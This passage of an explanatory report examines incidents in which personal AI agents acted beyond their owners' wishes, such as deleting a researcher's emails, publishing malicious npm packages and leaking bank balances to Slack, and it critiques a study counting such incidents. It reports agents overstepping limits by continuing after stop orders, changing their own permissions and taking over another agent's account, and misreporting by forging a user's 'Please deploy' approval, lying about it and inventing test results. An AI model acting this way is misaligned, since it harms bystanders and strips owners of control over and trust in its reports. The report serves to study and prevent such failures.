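The damage was limited to her own mailbox, so this was not an unrequested public action. But the cause she describes could just as easily lead to one. If she had asked the agent to draft replies but not send them yet, and it had lost the second instruction, it could have sent hundreds of emails to other people.

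Models process text in short pieces called tokens, which average about four characters in English, and each model has a maximum number it can take as input. Suppose Marta's agent uses a model with a maximum of 10,000 tokens, and the software compacts the conversation once it passes 7,500. These numbers are invented and far too small for a real model. Marta asks the agent to suggest emails to delete and to change nothing until she agrees.

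1. The fixed part of the input, which includes AGENTS.md and the descriptions of the tools, takes up 2,000 tokens. Marta's message adds 25.
2. The agent fetches her emails in batches of 20, at 1,000 tokens a batch. After five batches, the input has grown to 7,025 tokens.
3. The sixth batch brings it to 8,025, which is over the threshold. The software keeps the last two batches word for word and has a model summarise everything older, which is Marta's message and the first four batches, or 4,025 tokens.
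4. The summary is 300 tokens long. It records that Marta is clearing out her inbox and lists the emails that look like junk, but it omits her order to wait.
5. The next input contains the fixed part, the summary and the last two batches, 4,300 tokens in all. The model now has a clear-out in progress, a list of junk and a tool for deleting email.

Deleting the junk then looks like the obvious next step. Compaction starts with the oldest messages, and Marta's was the oldest in the conversation. It made up only 0.6% of the text that the software summarised. A trial run on 60 emails would have used 5,025 tokens and never reached the threshold, which would explain why Yue saw no problem in her test inbox. Real limits are much higher. OpenClaw's *Compaction* gives the example of a model with a million-token limit, where compaction starts at 750,000 tokens.

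Yue's explanation is plausible, and her agent's files could confirm it. Compaction changes only what the model receives, and the software keeps both the full conversation and the summary on disk. If the summary from that evening omits her rule, she is right. If it includes the rule, the model broke an instruction it had received, which would be more worrying. The screenshot that Willison describes shows the agent's commands and Yue's messages, but not the summary. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, presents compaction as Yue's belief about what happened.

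The agent later admitted that it had violated Yue's instructions, but this does not help decide between these possibilities. She had asked whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval, and her question put the rule back into the model's input. The news reports, the entry in the OECD's incident database and the one in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues all appear to be based on her posts, so the amount of coverage does not make the story better supported.

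*Context Window & Compaction*, from an earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation, already described the basic procedure of compaction, which summarises older messages and keeps recent ones. The current version protects the owner's words better. When a conversation is too long to summarise in full, the software reserves a quarter of the summariser's input for the owner's older messages, and it tries to keep the current request through repeated compactions. OpenClaw still warns that older details and pending requests can drop out if they do not fit. Routine compaction happens silently unless the owner turns on notifications. A rule in AGENTS.md is safer than one in the conversation because it is in the fixed part of the input, which compaction does not change.

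### Orders to stop

Yue was away from her computer and tried to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", about a minute apart. The agent kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Compaction keeps recent messages, so it cannot easily explain why the agent continued.

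The likely reason is in the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). The software compares incoming messages with a list of stop phrases and ends the agent's run if one matches, regardless of what the model would have done. The new version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. Before then, both phrases probably reached the agent as ordinary text, which a model can take into account only the next time the software calls it. The notes do not mention Yue, but two of the additions are her exact words, and the Openclaw Newsletter covered the release and her deleted inbox in the same issue.

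A shorter list of stop phrases already existed that evening, so a bare "stop" might have worked. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" may fail even now, and few people in a panic would think to send the phrase alone.

This also affects how to classify the case. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list it as an example of misalignment and describe the agent as "explicitly ignoring" Yue's commands. That assumes the commands were in the model's input before it chose its next action. They acknowledge that an unwanted deletion can also come from a failure to recall instructions, which is close to what Yue describes.

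A stop order reportedly failed on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download code packages, with much worse consequences for outsiders. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent suggested making dummy packages for educational purposes and obtained its owner's credentials. It then published malicious packages to the live registry instead of keeping them in an isolated test, and carried on when the owner told it to stop. The owner could not take the packages down because the agent had caused problems with the account's two-factor authentication.

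If this is accurate, two limits failed. The owner seems to have believed that the exercise was a test, but nothing in the software or the account kept the agent off the live registry. The order to stop also failed, and even if it had worked, the published packages would have stayed online. Anyone who installed one in the meantime would have been exposed to harmful code, even if they had no connection to the agent or its owner.

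The evidence is thin. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that this case, unlike most in their collection, has no transcript, so they rely on what appears to be an authentic email exchange with an expert on malware in open-source software. They do not name the owner or the packages, or say how many people downloaded the packages. Someone who had published malware on purpose would also have a reason to blame an agent. The registry's records could show which account published the packages and when, but only the agent's transcript could show who proposed them and what the owner had approved.

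In another case in the same study, an agent was supposed to fetch a verification code. It kept going through repeated orders to stop, used its owner's address to sign up for an email service for agents, and began to obtain an access key. It is unclear from the description whether the stop messages reached the model in time, so the cause could be the same as in Yue's case.

### Shane Mac's two agents

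Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, believed he had separated his private life from his work. He used two agents on Grok Bot, a service from SpaceXAI. One, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. He had linked the other, "Chief of Staff", to his company's Slack. After weeks without trouble, Personal CFO posted details of his finances to a team chat on Slack, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The post included his current and savings account balances, the construction costs of a house project, and regular payments for Netflix and car insurance.

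Mac says the agent confused chat groups with similar names and "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". He had apparently asked for something, and the agent sent it to the wrong people. Nothing in the report suggests that he had told either agent never to discuss his money at work. He had relied on the separation to make such a rule unnecessary.

But the separation cannot have been complete, because Personal CFO reached Slack. Its name did not restrict where it could post, and the report does not explain how it got access. The two agents may have shared a connection, one may have been able to pass messages through the other, or Mac may have given Personal CFO access and forgotten about it.

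His one enforced limit, read-only access, seems to have worked, since the report mentions no missing money. Read-only access stops an agent from making payments, but not from sharing what it reads. Once the balances were in the model's input, the agent could send them through any connected tool that could send messages.

A limit on recipients, like the one Chris Boyd's agent needed, would have kept the message in a private chat with Mac. Such a limit should identify a chat by its unique ID, since agents tend to mix up names. In the same report, Shalini Dinesh of Austin says Muse merged two children with the same first name into one guest on the list for her son's birthday party.

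The software may instead have delivered the message to the wrong chat after the model chose the right one. Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw fixed similar faults, in which a reply meant for one service could follow outdated routing information to another. Grok Bot is a different product, and Mac reports only that its team told him they had fixed the problem. The transcript would show which chat the model had named. Owners can take the same precaution in either case. OpenClaw advises people to keep agents that handle personal data private and to use separate installations and credentials for team work.

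### Annica Benning's approval link

Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, uses an agent from a startup called Instinct through her iPhone's Messages app. It has ordered goods, cars and flights for her. Before the agent pays by credit card, the software requires her to approve the purchase through a link it sends her.

After returning a swimsuit, she asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same shop. It chose a bikini and sent her a link to approve the purchase. She told the Journal that she never approved it, but she received an email confirming the order and could not cancel it. She believes the order went through because the agent paid with store credit and the approval step covered only cards.

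This is another private case, in which the shop made a sale and Benning was left with a bikini she hoped to return. If her explanation is right, the approval step worked as designed, but it applied only to a payment method, while she thought it covered anything that cost her money. An agent could then spend her money without approval if it found store credit, a gift card or an account that sends the bill later. The link for the bikini made this harder to notice because it looked like a request for consent, even though the purchase did not depend on her answer.

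Instinct also booked Benning a table at a New York restaurant, although it had been told she had other plans that evening. She had asked it to handle her dinner reservations, so she had authorised bookings in general, but not this one. The restaurant had a no-show fee of $50 a person, which it agreed to waive when the agent cancelled. A check on card payments might not have caught this booking either, because a reservation can create a debt without an immediate payment. Unlike the bikini, the booking also affected an outsider, since the restaurant was holding a table that Benning would not use.

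### The email to the FBI

In September 2026, a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. The claim spread after Katie Miller posted a screenshot on X, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*. The original Reddit post has disappeared, and the newspaper could not verify the claim.

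In the screenshot, ChatGPT appears to admit that it had "crossed a serious line". It describes searching the connected account for FBI contacts, writing and sending an email, and receiving a "SENT" confirmation from Gmail. The user complained that there had been no warning and no offer to proofread. They had apparently expected to see a draft first, but it is unclear from the report whether they had asked for one, set up an approval step or assumed that there was one.

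Any model with access to a mailbox and a tool for using it can send email, as AI Village's agents did hundreds of times, so readers who dismissed the story because they thought ChatGPT could only chat had a poor reason. A better reason for doubt is that screenshots are easy to fake, and even a genuine one would show only the model's own account, written after someone had complained to it.

Several records could settle the matter:

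- The email itself, with its full technical headers, from the Sent folder or preferably from the recipient. This would show that the message existed and when it left the account.
- Google's record of the apps connected to the account, which would show whether ChatGPT had permission to send email or only to read it.
- A public share link to the whole conversation, which is harder to fake than a screenshot. It should show what the user had asked for before the email went out, though it might not include every action the software took.
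- OpenAI's log of the request to send the email and of any approval the user gave. This would be the best evidence on consent, because the user could have clicked a button without understanding it, as Robb did.

The newspaper's report contains no such record, so the claim is a second-hand account of an anonymous post and should not count as a documented case.

### Written limits and enforced limits

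Yue's rule was text, so it could work only if the model had it in its input and followed it. The checks on Benning's card and Mac's bank accounts were enforced by software outside the model. The main differences are in how each kind of limit can fail:

| Limit | What has to apply it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a conversation | The model | Compaction drops it, or the model does not follow it |
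| Rule in AGENTS.md | The model | Someone edits the file, the software truncates it, or the model does not follow it |
| Approval step | The agent's software | It covers too few actions, or the owner has approved them all in advance |
| Account permission | The bank, email provider or other service | It is too broad, or the agent has another account |

An owner can easily mistake a written instruction, such as "confirm before acting", for a limit that the software enforces. By default, when OpenClaw has one trusted owner, it runs commands on the computer without asking for approval. The developers describe this as an intentional choice for convenience, and owners can choose a stricter setting. Owners could already require approval for commands in February 2026, and Yue's screenshot shows the agent deleting emails through such commands. If she had required approval for each one, the software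 would have stopped at the first deletion, whether or not the agent still had her instruction.

OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains how these controls work. The owner can remove a tool from the agent, and a rule that denies a tool always overrides one that allows it. When a command needs approval, the owner's approval covers only that exact command, the folder it will run in and the contents of the files involved. If any of these changes after approval, the software blocks the command. It also blocks the command by default if it cannot request approval.

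These controls still have gaps like the one in Benning's approval step. OpenClaw's tool policy restricts tools by name, not by what they do. If an owner blocks the tool for writing files but lets the agent run commands, the agent can still write files by running a command. To restrict effects, the owner needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what any command can reach.

Permissions set at the service do not depend on the agent's software. Google, for example, lets users give an app permission to read a Gmail account but not to change it or send email from it. With only that permission, Yue's agent could have suggested deletions, which was all she had asked for, but could not have deleted any emails. The same permission would have prevented the alleged email to the FBI.

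An agent can sometimes get around even an enforced limit. In one incident listed by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the owner revoked an agent's access to Discord, a chat service, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another, an agent built on Google's Gemini edited a configuration file on GitHub and changed its own permission from read to write. Both descriptions summarise users' posts on X, so they are weak evidence about how often this happens. But they suggest that an agent should not be able to change the settings that restrict it or have access to credentials it does not need.

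Enforced limits also make agents less useful. An agent that needs approval for every message can do little while its owner sleeps, and an owner who receives forty requests a day will soon look for an "Allow Always" button. MJ Rathbun's owner had already told the agent not to ask about replies. A simple permission also cannot allow helpful comments while blocking cruel ones, because both use the same tool and account. An owner who wants an agent to post on its own therefore still has to rely on written instructions for what it says. Enforced limits can mainly control where it posts, how often and to whom.

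## How owners found out and what they did

Owners who rely on written instructions to control what an agent posts can learn only afterwards whether it followed them. MJ Rathbun's owner, who left the fullest record, learned from the agent itself. By the owner's account, the agent messaged them about the negative reaction after it had linked to its attack in the matplotlib thread. The owner replied only, "you should act more professional." "I'm sure the mob expects more," they wrote later, in the statement that Shambaugh reproduces. They did not date the exchange, but if their reply prompted the agent's apology, which it posted on the day of the attack, they knew within hours.

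The agent ran for six more days, and the owner has never explained why. Shambaugh guesses that the owner was too interested in how the experiment would turn out to end it. The owner could publish on the agent's blog, so they could presumably have deleted the attack. They could also have paused the scheduled runs or withdrawn the order to answer people without asking, but their statement doesn't mention any of these options.

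When the owner came forward, they stayed anonymous and called the project a social experiment. They apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, although he had by then published three posts about the incident. According to The Decoder, they also told the agent, "We had good intentions, but things just didn't work out."

Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub's staff not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain. By the time he wrote about the owner, the account was no longer active. The agent's blog also had a new post by then, and its title, "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", suggests the owner had decided to shut the agent down.

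### Who told the owners

The other owners' cases are less well documented. Two more involve Instinct, the agent that bought Annica Benning's bikini. In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that it had sent an innocuous email from her account without checking with her first, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. In September, another investor asked Instinct to get him a table at a sought-after New York restaurant. When he next tried to log in to the booking service Resy, he found that Resy had deactivated his account. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent* relays CNN's report that the agent had been contacting Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day". Fingerprint sells software for detecting such agents, so it has an interest in the story.

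| Owner | Who or what told them | How soon | What stopped the agent | Repair | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's owner | The agent | Not reported | Apparently the owner, about a week after the attack | Conditional apology; the attack stayed online | Six more days |
| Chris Boyd | Not reported, but many of the messages came to him | Not reported | He shut it down | Not reported | Not reported |
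| Summer Yue | She saw it from her phone | While it was deleting emails | She ended its processes on the computer | Not reported | Not reported |
| Matt Robb | The agent | Within a day of handing over his listings | He disconnected it from most of his apps | Made amends with the buyer | Mostly stopped, may resume |
| Shane Mac | An employee | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
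| Annica Benning | The shop's email (bikini); the agent (dinner) | Not reported | Not reported | Could not cancel the bikini; the agent cancelled the dinner | Seems to have continued |
| Katie Jacobs Stanton | Not reported | Not reported | She disconnected her email | Not reported | Not reported |
| Investor on Resy | Resy, by locking him out | At his next login | Resy's deactivation | Resy reinstated the account | Not reported |
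| Owner of an unrequested dating profile | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI Village's staff | Not reported, but recipients complained | Not reported | Bans on unsolicited email, then on pull requests | Not reported | Continued under the new rules |
| Bryan Jacobs (Tom) | Not reported | Not reported | Wikipedia's editors blocked it | Not reported | Not reported |
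| Nik Pash (Lobstar Wilde) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Impossible unless the recipient returned the tokens | Not reported |

Mint reports that Mac learned of the leak because someone at his company knew him and sent him a "heads up" with a screenshot. Most outsiders can't contact the owner directly. They can only reply to the account that wrote to them, and the agent reads the replies. The man waiting for Robb's keyboard sent several messages and got an automatic reply. Dan Abramov addressed his complaint about AI Village's emails to the agents and asked them to pass it on. At matplotlib, Shambaugh didn't know who the agent's owner was, so he had to appeal to them in public.

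In such cases the owner hears of a complaint only if the agent passes it on, and an owner can easily stop this by accident. MJ Rathbun's owner had told the agent to stop asking about comments on its pull requests. The agent reported the reaction to the attack anyway, but a model that took the order more literally might have kept answering critics on its own. Owners would avoid this problem by publishing a contact address that the agent can't access, or by having all replies forwarded to themselves as well as to the agent.

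Both the restaurant booking and the bikini order surprised Benning. The agent told her about the booking ("I went ahead and booked this"), but she learned from the shop's confirmation email that the bikini order had gone through. A shop sends a confirmation whether or not the agent mentions the purchase, so these emails are a better safeguard than the agent's own reports, provided they go to an inbox the agent doesn't manage.

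### Shutting the agent down

Ending the program is the surest way to stop an agent from acting again. Yue told her agent afterwards that she could not get it to stop until she had "killed all the processes on the host". She could do this because she was close enough to run to the computer. Someone who rents a server has to be able to log in to it, and someone whose agent is hosted by Meta or SpaceXAI depends on the controls the company provides.

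Boyd also shut his agent down, then changed its code to prevent further damage. Cryptopolitan's *OpenClaw AI agent goes rogue, spamming users after iMessage access granted*, which retells Bloomberg's report, quotes him as saying, "It wasn't buggy. It was dangerous." The article doesn't describe the change, so it is unclear whether he fixed a fault that other users also had. If the cause was a loop or an open setting, repairing the software was a better response than telling the model to send fewer messages.

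Shutting down an agent doesn't remove what it has already published or sent. MJ Rathbun's attack stayed on the web after the agent stopped, and Boyd's contacts still had the messages. Removing the material can destroy evidence, so Shambaugh wanted GitHub to keep the account that had attacked him. Saving a copy of the post before taking it down would have preserved the evidence and removed the attack from public view, and only the owner was well placed to do that on the first day.

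### Rewriting the instructions

Several owners responded by giving their agents new instructions. How useful these are depends on whether the old instructions caused the problem and on where the new ones are stored.

The owner told the agent, "You should act more professional." This addressed the tone of the attack but left in place the orders to blog about dealings with people on GitHub and to answer without asking first. The owner does not mention changing the personality file. Because the remark was only a message in a conversation, it would have lost its effect when the conversation ended, unless the agent saved it to a file.

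Yue's agent reported that it had written a "hard rule" into its memory that it must show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. If the rule went into MEMORY.md, later private sessions would start with it and compaction of a conversation would not remove it, which would address the cause Yue described. But the rule is still only an instruction to the model, and the agent kept the ability to delete emails.

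Robb told Muse never to agree to another pickup without checking with him. This filled a gap in his instructions, though Muse had apparently already gone below the minimum price he had set for another item.

At AI Village, Adam Binksmith had to issue two bans because the first left the agents' goal unchanged. A narrower goal, such as one that limited the agents' acts to people who had asked for help, would have dealt with both problems at once.

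Editors tried twice to silence Tom, the agent that Wikipedia blocked, and the second attempt failed. The Wikipedian inferred that Tom's owner had changed its code between the two attempts. If that change caused the failure, the owner responded to the complaints by removing the only means outsiders had found of stopping the agent.

### Narrowing its access

Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, the Los Angeles Times reports. This addressed the cause better than his new instruction did, because the trouble started with a standing permission to message buyers. He expects such agents to improve and may reconnect Muse. If he does, whether he allows messages once or always will matter more than anything he writes in the chat. He has since been testing Grok Bot, the product that posted Mac's bank balances to Slack.

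Robb disconnected Muse, apologised to the buyer and settled with him, but this did not undo all of the disclosure. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* quotes a later explanation in which Robb said that the agent had sent the message with his pickup address to "everyone that gave me an offer", so people other than the man who came to his door also have it. How many is not reported.

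Stanton cut off Instinct's access to her email, which was drastic given that she considered the email it had sent harmless. She had expected the agent to check with her before sending anything, according to Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. A setting that allowed drafts but not sending would have met that expectation and kept the agent useful.

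Disconnecting an account stops new access, but the agent may keep what it has already read. Claire Vo, who founded a company that makes AI products, cut Instinct's link to her Google account at 11 a.m. one day in August. At 2 p.m. it sent her a summary of her emails. According to the AI Incident Database, Instinct had stored copies of emails for later searches, and the newest copy apparently dated from before the disconnection, so the agent had not broken into her mailbox. But it was still using her correspondence, including anything her friends and colleagues had written in it, after she thought she had ended the arrangement.

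Instinct updated its privacy policy on 17 November 2026. According to Al Bayan, when a user disconnects Google Workspace, the company now undertakes to stop using and keeping the data it obtained directly from there, unless the law requires otherwise. When a user disconnects another service, Instinct stops receiving new data but may keep older data, including anything in the chat history, and the user has to ask separately for its deletion. An owner who disconnects an agent in a hurry could easily miss this step.

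### Apologising and disowning

Robb and MJ Rathbun's owner are the only owners in the table reported to have made amends with or apologised to an outsider. Robb reached a settlement with a man who had lost an evening. MJ Rathbun's owner posted a one-sentence conditional apology to Shambaugh on a blog but left the attack online. An apology cannot remove the cause of an incident, but a good one can repair some of the harm. Here, that would have included taking down or correcting the false claims about Shambaugh's motives.

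Owners also differ in how much responsibility they take for what their agents did. When someone asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's safeguards, she wrote, "Rookie mistake, to be honest." She explained that weeks of success on a small inbox had made her overconfident. Her answer is useful to other owners because it identifies a decision they can make differently. MJ Rathbun's owner wrote that they did not know why the agent had "decided" to publish the attack. That may be true, but it directs attention to the model's choice and away from the owner's orders, which the owner could have changed that same afternoon.

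Jacobs did less to disown Tom's edits. He called Wikipedia's ban an overreaction, so he seems to have objected more to the editors' response than to the edits. Pash explained the technical failure behind Lobstar Wilde's gift. His explanation could help prevent a repeat if the agent's software then checks its transaction history after every restart instead of relying on the model's input.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

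Many owners first ask the agent why it acted as it did. Suppose Marta discovers that her agent has offered her lawnmower for €60 and asks why. The software sends the model a new input containing her question, the instruction files and the conversation with the buyer, but no record of the computation that produced the offer. The model then outputs a reason that fits the transcript, much as a stranger reading it could, perhaps that a quick sale seemed important to Marta. If she then asks whether it was really trying to please the buyer, her suggestion becomes part of the input and the next answer may agree with it, leaving her with two explanations and no way to choose between them.

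PC Press' *Nikada ne pitajte AI zašto greši* ("Never ask AI why it makes mistakes") makes the stronger claim that models have no capacity for introspection and answer questions about their mistakes from what they have learned about why AI fails. Even if models do have some insight into their own workings, a true explanation looks the same to the owner as an invented one.

In the article's example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's database. When he asked whether he could go back to an earlier state, the agent told him this was impossible. Lemkin later tried it, and it worked. Had he trusted the answer, he might have given up on data that he could still restore.

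An apology has the same weakness. When Yue asked her agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But she had just stated the rule in her question. Mac's bot confessed, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period," which mostly restates his complaint. Mac attributed the error to a mix-up of similar chat names. If he got that from the bot's explanation, it needs checking against the logs too.

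MJ Rathbun's late post about its own configuration shows that an agent may be able to add little to what is known about an incident. The most disputed question about its personality file is whether the owner or the agent made the file so combative. On this, the agent wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The owner had been switching between several companies' models, so the model that wrote the post may not have been the one that wrote the attack.

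Agents can also report things that never happened. A Meta employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tides received a message with the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never given it any banking information. He feared the accounts were another customer's. Reuters reviewed his post and more than two dozen others from inside the company for *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which The Straits Times carried. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said many of the messages that looked like mixed-up accounts were hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the details. If this message was one of them, it exposed no other customer's data, but owners would also have to doubt Muse's reports of its own actions.

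The agents' answers can still be useful. Instinct told Vo that it had kept earlier emails so that it could search them, and later reporting supports this. Muse gave Robb a timeline of the evening at his building, with times he could compare with the chat. The answers are most useful when they point to a record the owner can open, such as a sent email, a command or a saved file. It is therefore better to ask an agent which messages it sent after six o'clock, and where they are, than to ask why it acted as it did.

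### What the makers did

Meta contacted Robb, and their review of the logs found that Muse had at least some authority to act and that one button press was mostly to blame. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times mentions no change to that button or to how Muse explains it. Meta admitted the separate error over his minimum price without further comment.

The company had a similar argument with Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., who reported that Muse had read text messages on his Mac although he thought he had refused it access. David Singleton of the Muse team replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Aten is certain that he did not. His more important objection, quoted by Engadget, is that a product should not leave people "surprised by this kind of thing", and that holds even if he did opt in.

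Meta's own staff had similar surprises. One employee received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A colleague found that on Android phones Muse had default permission to read notifications, which can include the text of messages. Roberts told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant, and described the cases as "isolated incidents". Reuters then reproduced the access to Signal messages with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit research group. This is stronger evidence against Meta's assurance than any single complaint, because the testers did not have to rely on a user's memory of what they had clicked.

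The other companies have described their repairs only in general terms. Mac says the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem, but he does not report what it changed. Helping the agent tell similar chat names apart would make his accident less likely, but an agent with access to his bank balances could still post to his company's Slack unless the team also blocked it from doing so. According to the AI Incident Database, Spear Street Technology, which makes Instinct, said after Stanton's complaint that it had changed the product to block certain actions. Stanton cannot tell from that whether these include sending an email unasked.

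Peter Steinberger replied to Boyd's complaint that OpenClaw was "simply not done yet". He said he had brought in a security expert and the program was meant for people who understood the risks. OpenClaw's code is public, so outsiders can check at least some of what followed. For example, the release notes include the stop phrases that OpenClaw added after Yue's incident, and anyone can test them.

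On 2 October 2026 Apple announced new operating-system controls for the Mac, because agents were gaining broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". It did not name Muse or any other product. These controls would still work when an agent's own settings are confusing or its maker's assurances are wrong. They would not have helped Robb, whose agent ran on Meta's computers and used a Marketplace account that he had connected himself.

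## How often such incidents happen and what staged tests show

Most of the cases so far are known because an owner, a victim or a reporter published them. Agents that worked for months without trouble left no such record, so these cases cannot show how often an agent goes against its owner. The most systematic count comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They searched X for posts in which users showed an AI system misbehaving and found 698 separate incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

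They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's users or developers intend. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, such as openly deleting files the user wanted to keep. Public acts by personal agents are only part of the collection, probably a small part.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

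The search returned 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word for misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The search terms ranged from "without permission" to "yikes", so most of the results were irrelevant. A cheap language model removed 94.6% of the posts, leaving 183,420. It was instructed to keep anything borderline because a stronger model would check the posts that remained.

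That stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. When in doubt, it was to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error. Only 895 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had these incidents:

| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Ranges from irrelevant posts to odd behaviour with a plausible innocent explanation | Not counted |
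| 5 | Clear evidence and no likelier innocent explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source open to doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that was limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

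Merging posts about the same incident mattered because a few stories dominated the 895 posts. Summer Yue's deleted emails alone accounted for 112. The software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. A final review covered every group of three or more posts. The researchers call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

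At least one decision in the review was doubtful. A group of five posts about Replit, a company whose coding agent had deleted users' work, was split into five incidents. The researchers describe one of the five as a later report of a database deletion already in the group, another as a follow-up on a deleted codebase, and a third as a round-up of several companies' agents, so two or three incidents would have been a better count. An error of this size hardly changes a total of 698, but smaller groups got no such review and may contain similar mistakes.

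### How far to trust the scores

To test the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts. The researchers measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the squared differences between two sets of scores with the differences that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.70, so their squared disagreement was 30% of the level expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the best result of nine models. It gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the task.

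These are good results, but they show little about how consistently raters separate a 4 from a 5, which decides whether a post counts as an incident. The agreement measure squares the difference between scores, so a 4 against a 5 adds only 1 to the disagreement, while a 1 against a 5 adds 16. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a scorer who was consistently one point stricter would have found 182 incidents instead of 698. The 52 posts were also a deliberate mixture of good examples and irrelevant posts, on which raters can agree more easily than on borderline cases.

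The matplotlib attack received the only 8. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give three main reasons: the agent took several steps towards a goal, tried to manipulate a person who controlled an important piece of software, and went beyond its owner's instructions and intentions. The last reason depends on the anonymous owner's unverified denial, and the owner had told the agent to blog and answer people without asking. The agent also acted openly, publishing the attack under its own account and linking to it in the thread. The case deserves a high score for severity and documentation, but it is a poor example of scheming in the strict sense.

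### How many were public acts by personal agents

The study's main table lists 26 different examples, one of them twice. Three seem to be unrequested public actions by personal agents: the matplotlib attack, the malicious packages on npm, and the agent that took over another agent's Discord account to keep posting. The count of three is based on the table's short descriptions and is not the researchers' own.

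Two more examples are doubtful. One is the agent that used its owner's address to open an account with an email service, which involved an outside company but perhaps no other person. In the other, Claude wrote itself a message in the user's voice, ending "Please deploy", and treated it as approval to publish a website. When the user objected, Claude claimed that the user had sent the message. Visitors could presumably see the site, but it is unclear from the description whether it was a private project or a company's. This example also matters for approval steps, because a model may be able to write the owner's consent itself if the software accepts any text that looks like it.

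The other 21 examples mostly involve code, files, permissions and false reports to the user. One agent invented results for a trading strategy it had never tested, and another pretended for seven hours to be a different company's model. Outside the table, the study discusses Lobstar Wilde's gift of tokens, which would bring the number of public acts to four.

The researchers chose the table's 26 examples to illustrate kinds of behaviour, not to represent all 698 incidents, so the three public acts among them are not a basis for estimating the total number.

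Their method is also better at finding private mishaps than public ones. An owner whose agent deletes a folder can post a screenshot of the session. The buyer waiting outside Matt Robb's building had only the chat, which did not show what Robb had told Muse. Under the scoring instructions, a post without a transcript must score 0, and the npm case was included only as a rare exception. A stranger who receives an odd email may not know that an agent sent it, and an owner who never learns what the agent did cannot post about it.

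### What the rise does and does not show

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. If incidents had grown only as fast as those posts, the last period would have had about 112, so the growth in posts doesn't explain the other roughly 207.

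The share of posts containing good evidence nearly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.60%, so the rise can't be explained just by people posting more about AI misbehaviour. General negativity about AI explains even less of the rise, because posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew only 1.3-fold. Chance is not a plausible explanation at these numbers, and neither is a change of scorer, because the same model rated posts from the whole period.

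The count still depends on three things that the study could not measure separately:

incidents found = tasks given to AI systems × incidents per task × share of incidents that users post with evidence

Many combinations would multiply to 4.9. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Explanation | Tasks | Incidents per task | Share posted with evidence | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More use | × 4.9 | × 1 | × 1 | × 4.9 |
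| More use and more posting | × 3.5 | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 4.9 |
| Worse behaviour | × 1 | × 4.9 | × 1 | × 4.9 |
| Better behaviour, hidden by growth | × 7 | × 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 4.9 |

In the last row, systems became twice as reliable at each task while the number of incidents still rose almost fivefold.

More use must account for some of the rise. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, so its users could have contributed almost nothing to the first period, but by the last period it was among the most talked-about programs in the field. People also had more reason to post evidence by then, because the stories of Yue's inbox and the matplotlib attack had shown that a screenshot of a disobedient agent could attract a large audience. Incidents per task may also have risen, even if the underlying models had not become less obedient, because an agent with a mailbox and a shell can do things that a chatbot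 in October could not.

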